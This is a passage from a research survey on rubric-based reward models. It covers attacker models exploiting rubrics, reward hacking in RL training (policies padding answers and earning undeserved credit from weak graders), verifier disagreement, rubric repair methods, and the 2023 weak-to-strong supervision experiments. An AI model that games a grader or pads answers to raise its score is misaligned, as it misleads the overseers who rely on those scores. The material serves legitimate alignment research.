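| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

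More capable models generally wrote safer rubrics. On the 150 tasks, the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4-mini is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between models of similar capability are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol (15 exploited rubrics) and DeepSeek V4-Flash (25) is not significant either, although Qin and colleagues place these two models in different tiers.

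The rates on the hard tasks are inflated because Qin and colleagues chose tasks on which at least two of three reference writers had failed. The reference writers were probably Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which would explain why Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini on the hard tasks but better on the 150.

Most of the rates also come from a single rubric per task. When the three older Claude models wrote several new rubrics for each hard task, their rates fell from 71% to 63%, from 96% to 82% and from 98% to 82%. The 18-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 was still larger than chance would explain.

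Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics per task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks the attacker exploited some of them but not others. The attacker and grader account for part of this variation, since repeating the test with identical rubrics changed 3 of 22 verdicts. Still, Opus 4.8 could evidently write a safe rubric for many of the tasks where it sometimes wrote an unsafe one.

On the 150 tasks, the three older Claude models failed mostly where the evidence was too thin or the sources conflicted. The attacker exploited 52% to 60% of their rubrics for thin evidence, 16% to 24% for conflicting sources, and none for questions with a false premise. Thin evidence may be harder to handle because the writer has to notice what is absent, whereas a document that contradicts a false premise gives the writer a fact to put in the rubric.

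### Specific criteria and outside information

Qin and colleagues also turned the certificates themselves into rubrics, and the attacker exploited none of the 45 on the hard tasks. This isn't an independent test, because the verifier used the same certificates, and zero out of 45 is compatible with a true exploitation rate of up to about 6%. The result still suggests that much safer rubrics are possible for these tasks than the ones the models wrote. Like the reference answers in the medical and exam experiments, the certificates supply information about what a good answer contains.

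A deliberately poor generic rubric, which rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging on every task, had a rate of 64%. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because an attacker can tell from specific criteria exactly which claims will earn points. But the comparison is biased against the models' rubrics, because the hard tasks were chosen for failures of model-written rubrics and not of the generic one.

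Specific criteria can also protect against false answers if the facts in them are right. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a convincing error, using detailed rubrics whose writer had access to the relevant medical knowledge. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer won 79% of the time, counting ties as half. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Detailed rubrics also reduced the differences between stronger and weaker graders. The ivermectin rubric was just as specific, but it treated a false claim as fact.

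### Telling the writer to respect the evidence

The writers might have failed simply because they lacked an instruction. To test this, Qin and colleagues told three of them that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, without hinting that the question was unanswerable.

| Rubric writer | Exploited, original instructions | Exploited, added instruction |
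|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

All three writers' rates on the hard tasks fell, but only Sonnet 5's improvement is statistically significant, and it would not remain so after correction for three comparisons. Most of the improvement came on tasks with too little evidence, where the total number of exploited rubrics across the three writers fell from 31 to 20. On tasks where sources conflicted, it fell only from 27 to 23.

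Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the added instruction made rubrics too favourable to refusals. With the original instructions, rubrics from three Claude models ranked the correct answer first on all 48 answerable control questions. But the deliberately poor generic rubric also did well on these questions, so testing rubrics on them would only catch extreme cases.

### Choosing answers without an attacker

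An attacker who reads the rubric and ignores the truth is a severe test of it. In a smaller, milder experiment on 18 hard tasks, a Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers to each question without seeing the rubric, which an Opus model had written. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have selected an honest one. On the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave a dishonest one 28% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing at random.

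A rubric that an attacker can exploit may still be useful for choosing among ordinary answers. Training a model against the rubric falls somewhere between these two cases, because the model doesn't see the rubric but learns to repeat whatever raises its score.

### How much the verifier changes the result

In the test of its own rubrics, Opus 5 was the writer, the attacker and the verifier. Replacing it with GPT-5.5 as the attacker reduced the number of exploited rubrics only from 16 to 15 on the 45 hard tasks and from 12 to 10 on the 150. But replacing the verifier made a large difference. Qin and colleagues kept Opus 5's rubrics, GPT-5.5's answers and the grader's scores fixed, and had three models check the answers against the certificates.

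| Verifier | Exploited rubrics | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 75.6% |

The other two verifiers flagged all 15 of the answers that Opus 5 flagged, along with many more. Opus 5 may be too lenient, or the others too strict, and no person has judged these answers independently. In an earlier check on different answers, one of the researchers agreed with the Opus verifier on 38 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, but these rejections don't show that it is too strict, because each answer omitted something the certificate required or misattributed a figure.

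Opus 5's first place among the rubric writers is therefore uncertain. If it accepts a faulty inference when writing a rubric, it may accept the same inference when checking an answer, and the failure would go uncounted. Qin and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of all eleven writers using another verifier, which might have changed the writers' order as well as their rates.

By contrast, changing the grader did not change the verdict in 60 cases, although only ten of them involved a dishonest answer. The grader applies the rubric as written, whereas the verifier has to decide whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

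Other studies have found this kind of judgment unreliable. In *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering over Korean policy reports, a model judged whether answers to unanswerable questions were refusals. It agreed with people in 45 of 80 cases, while a rule-based method agreed in 67. Answers can be hard to classify because some admit the gap in the evidence and then offer related information anyway. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten models identical evidence for each claim, and none was the most accurate on all three datasets. The largest of three Qwen models was the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another, so choosing a larger verifier doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

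### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also use attacks to improve a rubric. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write a poor answer that passes every criterion. If a second check confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, the model revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. They tested the rubrics on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader throughout.

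| Rubric writer | Accuracy with first draft | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.4% | 86.3% |

Repair improved every model's rubrics, but the first drafts from DeepSeek V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 were still better than the other three models' repaired ones. On a set of difficult chat requests, the first drafts from all five models scored between 72.6% and 75.8%, and GLM-5.1's scored lowest. The writer's ability apparently matters most when a question has a correct answer that a strong model can work out and include in the rubric.

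Most of the gain depended on having the model write an actual flawed answer. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the writer, average accuracy over nine sets of answer pairs rose from 70.1% to 77.1% with the full method, but only to 71.7% when the model described possible flaws instead. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise argue that models can't properly judge their own rubrics without outside signals.

In RubricArmor, however, the same model writes the rubric, attacks it and confirms the flaws, so its mistakes can remain in the revised version. A model that infers a probability of zero from missing trials would find no flaw in the ivermectin rubric. A better rubric writer leaves fewer such flaws, but finding the rest requires a verifier that can recognise an unsupported conclusion, and even frontier models disagree about which conclusions are unsupported.

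## Training a model against a rubric it learns to exploit

Unlike the attacker in Qin and colleagues' test, a policy in training can't read the rubric, but it gets far more attempts. In the medical runs described below, it wrote sixteen answers to each of about 12,500 questions in each of five passes, for roughly a million scored attempts. Training makes any habit that raises the score more common, whether or not the rubric writer foresaw it.

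A rubric can therefore rank existing answers well and still fail in training. Among ordinary medical answers, one that lists more symptoms probably comes from a model that knows more medicine, so points for listing symptoms tend to go to the better answer. But a model trained to earn those points learns to list symptoms whether or not they are relevant or true. No model was giving such answers when the rubric was written, so it did not need to penalize them.

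A score can rise without the answer improving, either because the grader makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. The rubric may omit things an answer should avoid as well as things it should include. For example, if no criterion covers false claims, even a grader that applies the rubric perfectly won't take points off an answer about garlic oil for including made-up health benefits.

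### Weak and strong graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics, changing only the grader between runs. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. On medical answers that Qwen wrote before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

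Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to pass and calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models fail}}{\text{weight of all newly passed criteria}}$$

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
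| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader, are consistent with this. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. The weak grader's own scores rose throughout training, so they did not show that the policy had begun to get worse.

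The undeserved passes fell into three groups of similar size. A grader passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited a point that the answer implied but never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was almost the same. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an answer still earned credit for a criterion after the researchers deleted the passage that had satisfied it.

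Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

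In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-8B. On difficult medical questions, the score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%. They then dropped a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single trick would always work. This made the later decline smaller but didn't prevent it. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 16 points from its peak when they dropped half the criteria, compared with 22 points when they kept them all.

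### What a stronger grader did not fix

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

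| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may have happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might go wrong. During training, the policy's answers almost tripled in length. The share of "include" criteria they met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%.

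The strong grader still limited the loss of quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 with the strong grader and 1.65 with the weak one.

No people judged these answers, and the instructions to the panel probably made the losses look larger. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The correctness score also depends on the number of errors, so a longer answer scores lower even if the same proportion of its claims is false. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's.

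Strong graders don't reliably prevent padding either. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same rubrics and five graders. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to 97% after. In another run, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, a length penalty halved the average length of answers without lowering their average score.

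*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* confirms the reversal in medicine but attributes much of it to adding up scores on individual criteria. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

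When a rubric adds up the points for each criterion, an answer can make up for missing the important one by meeting minor ones. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. In the garlic example, suppose the botulism warning (weight 4) and the method (weight 3) form one group, and the two minor criteria form another. Answer A still scores 0.70. Answer B, which lacks the warning, now gets no credit for its method and drops from 0.60 to 0.30.

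Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit when an answer has certain serious faults, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Part of that gap may be due to the untrained model answering cautiously, since its answers met few of the other requirements.

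The harm also depended on the subject. Two judge models, comparing answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers but the trained model's writing and dialogue. They disagreed about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Grouping can't supply a missing criterion, and a quality can suffer even when the rubric covers it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the rubric score fell while the total rose, because policies favoured the qualities with the most criteria.

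### Graders that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a grader is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. They used GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the gold standard for quality. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these graders scored immediately, while others reasoned first. They also trained most of the reasoning graders on GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. They then used the graders' scores as the reward for training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

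The policies trained against graders that didn't reason all ended up scoring well with their own grader and badly with the gold standard. Using a larger grader only delayed this. Policies trained against reasoning graders that had learned from the gold standard's reasoning kept earning higher scores from the gold standard. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a policy could earn high scores even from the gold standard without deserving them.

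A grader's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened in training. On the scale below, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Grader | Agreement | Gold standard's scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold standard's rubrics | 89.7 | fell after a peak |
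| 8B, reasoning, not shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The second row tests a distilled rubric. The gold standard wrote a rubric for each request, and the weaker grader used it both while learning to grade and while supervising the policy. Before the 14B model had any training as a grader, these rubrics raised its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, so they helped it judge fixed answers, but they didn't stop the reward hacking. Lin's result that cheap graders suffice for exam papers may therefore not hold once a policy is learning from their scores.

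### Why the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric's mistakes about excellent answers do far more harm than its mistakes about poor ones. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ as follows:

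$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential makes high-scoring answers far more common. If the starting model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, answers scoring above 0.9 make up 63% of the trained model's output, and those below 0.5 make up less than 1%.

Now let $q(u)$ be the true quality of an answer with score $u$, with quality also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The trained model's average quality is

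$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a perfect rubric raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A rubric that ranks the worse half of answers in reverse order gives almost the same result, because the trained model hardly ever writes those answers. If the rubric ranks the better half in reverse order, the average reaches only 0.60.

The formula assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores. A rubric that rewards padding violates this assumption, so the argument covers only some of the failures above. It does explain why a rubric can look accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide for an improving policy.

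To improve rubrics where it matters most, Zhang and colleagues use a simple loop:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the question alone.
2. A grader scores a pool of answers with it, and the two best go forward.
3. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes the two and adds or revises criteria accordingly.
4. The new rubric scores the pool again, and the process repeats.

Two strong answers about one patient with serious symptoms had tied. The revised rubric required an answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

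They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. GPT-4.1 then compared the result with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Answers used to improve the rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
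| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from a wider range of strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which probably favours the method, but the HealthBench scores rose too. Zhang and colleagues found that the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of fairly strong answers rose from 40% to 48–49%, counting ties as errors. On weaker answers, it rose only from 66% to about 70%. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it.

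The excellent answers came from models far stronger than the policy. A developer training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to sample from. Zhang and colleagues point out that sampling the policy's own answers is inefficient because excellent ones are rare. They mention longer reasoning and rewriting as alternatives, but the comparisons above rely on stronger models.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

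*EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the policy improves, because more answers pass every criterion. One response is to keep changing the rubric, as Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did in *DR Tulu* while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports.

GPT-4.1 first used search results to write a rubric for each question. At each training step, it read several of the policy's answers and what the policy had found, then proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that the existing rubric didn't cover, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. The system discarded criteria that gave every answer the same score and kept those with the widest spread of scores.

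When a rubric evolves during training, its writer only has to recognise how the policy cheats, not predict it. Evolving rubrics beat fixed ones by up to 2 points on average over three benchmarks, and the gap grew during training. But all three benchmarks use rubrics, so they could miss the kind of loss that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric. A criterion that produces a wide spread of scores may also be unsound, because the grader may be rewarding a trick that only some answers use.

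Shao and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy had started from, as both rubric writer and grader. After 1,000 steps, the average gain over four benchmarks was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT-4.1 models, so most of the benefit didn't require a stronger supervisor. But Qwen3-8B had the policy's answers to compare, and the policy had already learned from about 16,000 examples written by GPT-5.

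### Training on the rubric without a grader

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, removed the grader from training altogether. They began with the observation that a model's rubric score rises by 31 to 46 points if it can see the rubric while answering. Their method teaches the model to write more like this without seeing the rubric. The policy, or student, answers a question normally. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, has the rubric in its prompt and gives its own probabilities for each next word of the student's answer. Training then reduces the average difference between the two:

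$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,\,R,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, $T$ the length of the full answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and $D$ a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Across four models, self-distillation raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, about the same as GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader (5.9 and 4.5). It also reduced accuracy less in one medical run, where another model judged 30.5% of the original model's claims false, compared with 35.1% after self-distillation and 45.1% after GRPO.

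When the grader was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, however, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 against 35.9). Self-distillation is therefore a good substitute for a weak grader but not always for a strong one. The teacher also limits self-distillation, because the student can only learn to do what the starting model could already do with the rubric in view. In medicine, the student recovered about 20% of the advantage the starting model gained from seeing the rubric, and in science it recovered 11%.

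*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reported less favourable results for a similar method with a smaller generation budget. Training lowered the average score over seven benchmarks by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 for Qwen3-8B. Removing the grader also doesn't fix a poor rubric, as PaperGym's self-distillation runs with a weak rubric writer showed.

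## The 2023 experiment in which GPT-2-level models supervised GPT-4

Most of the rubric experiments used a strong model to write the rubrics, do the grading or supply the reference answers. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the only supervisor is much weaker than the model being trained. In their experiment, which appeared in December 2023, the supervisor labels examples instead of writing rubrics. The experiment started the research on weak-to-strong generalisation.

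The small supervisor stands in for people, and the large student for a future model more capable than people. Burns and colleagues imagine such a model writing a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably judge safe to run. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could check what the student had learned.

### Supervisors, students and tasks

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had learned only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" refers to a small member of this family, not to GPT-2 itself.

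For the first group of tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions. In an example from the science dataset SciQ, the model must judge whether "acid snow" is the right answer to a question about what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. The supervisor trained on correct labels for half of each dataset, then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as 0.7 for "yes". The student then trained on the supervisor's labels.

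In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the last task, it had to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred, using data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
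| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Preferences between chat answers | about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, but it is less clear by how much when the two models differed most in size. In their summary, Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, but their detailed results give a median of only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

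Predicting preferences is the task closest to grading with a rubric, since both involve judging open-ended answers, and it had the poorest results overall. Even with a supervisor close to it in size, the student rarely recovered a fifth of the gap. Burns and colleagues do not settle on a reason. A large model may have been trained on a great deal of scientific text but little information about what OpenAI's raters preferred, so it would have less existing knowledge about preferences for the weak labels to draw out. This would fit the RubricBench results, in which models often chose different criteria from people.

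The experiment also tested only the reward models' predictions. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against these models, and they list that as a test for later work. Because policies can exploit graders in rubric training, even a high PGR on this task would not have shown that the reward model was safe to train against.

PGR can be positive even when training made the student worse, because it compares the student with its supervisor. This happened in chess, where some large students did better than their small supervisors but worse than they had done before any training on puzzles. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also warns that learning directly from weaker models can damage abilities the student already has.

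### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. With unlimited examples, plain training should produce such a student, because it optimizes only for matching the supervisor's labels. The students in the experiment trained briefly on limited data, and they copied some of their supervisors' mistakes but not others.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on preferences. This isn't a usable method because finding the best point requires correct labels.

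Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The type of error mattered too. In one test, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors almost exactly and improved little on it. When Burns and colleagues replaced these errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Later mathematical work, including *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), confirms that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how useful it is to a student.

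### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Their version includes the student's own predictions as well as the weak labels:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "yes" on example $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's label. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for mismatch between a prediction and its target. The first term trains the student to match the supervisor's label, and the second trains it to match its own rounded answer. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero so that the student first learns the task from the labels. The weight then rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75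 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two terms together act like a single target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor's label is 0.3 and the student predicts 0.8, which is above the threshold. Training on the label alone would pull the prediction toward 0.3. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student's answer stays the same. If the supervisor's label were 0.9, in agreement with the student, the target would be 0.975, which would raise the prediction further.

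For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues were referring to this result when they announced that a GPT-2-level model could bring out close to GPT-3.5-level performance from GPT-4.

How much the confidence loss helped depended on the gap between supervisor and student. Small students did slightly worse with it, and on some datasets it lowered accuracy. It also makes the student more confident in its answer whether or not that answer is right, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor. The method also relies on an assumption about the balance of answers in the data. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes", which suits datasets with equal numbers of right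 and wrong answers but is impractical when a question has many possible answers.

### Intermediate models and extra text

Another method, *bootstrapping*, has a small model label examples for a slightly larger one, which then labels new examples for the next, until the largest model is trained. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved the chess results, especially for the largest students, but it brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on preferences. That makes sense, because chess was the only setting where PGR had fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, and so the only one where several small steps had an advantage over one large step.

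Burns and colleagues tried *unsupervised fine-tuning* on the preference task. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the chat answers, without telling it which ones people had preferred. This was meant to familiarize the student with the material before it learned from the labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. It reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the best point, which takes correct labels to find. However, some of the chat answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up knowledge that its supervisor could not have given it.

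### Where the analogy breaks down

Burns and colleagues point to two differences between their experiment and the problem they care about, both of which could make their results too optimistic.

A future model may imitate people much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including human mistakes, but little in their training teaches them how a small model errs. A student model that can predict its human supervisors' answers might give those answers even when it could give better ones.

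Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the student can easily copy its supervisor. They added a sentence to each question that gave away the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since real supervisors don't write their verdicts into the question. But it shows that the main result depends on the student being poor at imitation.

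The other difference is that the student's training text contains many questions like those in the tests, with answers written by people. Weak labels may therefore only have to bring out human-level answers that were already in that text in some form. A model that surpasses people would have to show abilities that nobody has written down, and these may be harder to bring out.

A small experiment with images partly addresses this. The student, DINO, had learned from unlabeled pictures, so its training had not included the task of naming what a picture shows. An older network, AlexNet, supervised it with labels that were 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Weak labels can evidently bring out an ability that was not demonstrated in the student's earlier training, although people still do this particular task well.

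People might also fail by labeling only easy questions, even if their labels are correct. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by one of the researchers, describes the hope that a model trained to tell the truth where people can check it will also do so where they can't. The chess data give some reason to doubt this. After training on correct solutions to easy puzzles, models improved on the test as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

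The main alternative to weak-to-strong training is *scalable oversight*, which the post's title refers to. It aims to improve the supervisor, for instance by having a model point out flaws in an answer or split a hard problem into parts that people can judge. A rubric that helps a weak grader mark an answer it could not have judged alone is an example of this approach. Developers can also use it alongside weak-to-strong training, which uses the supervisor's labels as they are and aims to get the student to learn the right thing from them.

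### Replications with open models

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiment with a 500-million-parameter supervisor, Qwen1.5, and an 8-billion-parameter student, Llama 3. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the results of Burns and colleagues, which show little benefit from the confidence loss for models of about these sizes.

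EleutherAI also tried using the trained student to relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels, but this did not consistently help. Removing the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal activity did not consistently help either. The team suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything such a model knows about these tasks.

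That suggestion now looks too pessimistic, at least for other models and tasks. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising published methods and recovered only 23% of the performance gap between a different pair of models, both small. AI agents later worked on the same problem and recovered far more.

### When the supervisor meets unfamiliar data

In the original experiment, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. People supervising an advanced model may have to judge work that is unfamiliar as well as difficult. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested supervision on unfamiliar data by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and having it label distorted ones for a DINO student.

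With 11 of 19 types of image distortion, plain training left the student less accurate than its supervisor. In one set of runs with images blurred as if by frosted glass, the supervisor was 9.6% accurate and the student 7.8%, while training on correct labels would have brought the student to 31.8%. The student had few correct labels to learn from because the supervisor got more than 90% of them wrong.

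Jeon and colleagues then used real image collections in which the new images came from different cameras, hospitals or years. They compared plain training with their method, RAVEN, which combines several supervisors. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Images | Supervisor | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN with three supervisors | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
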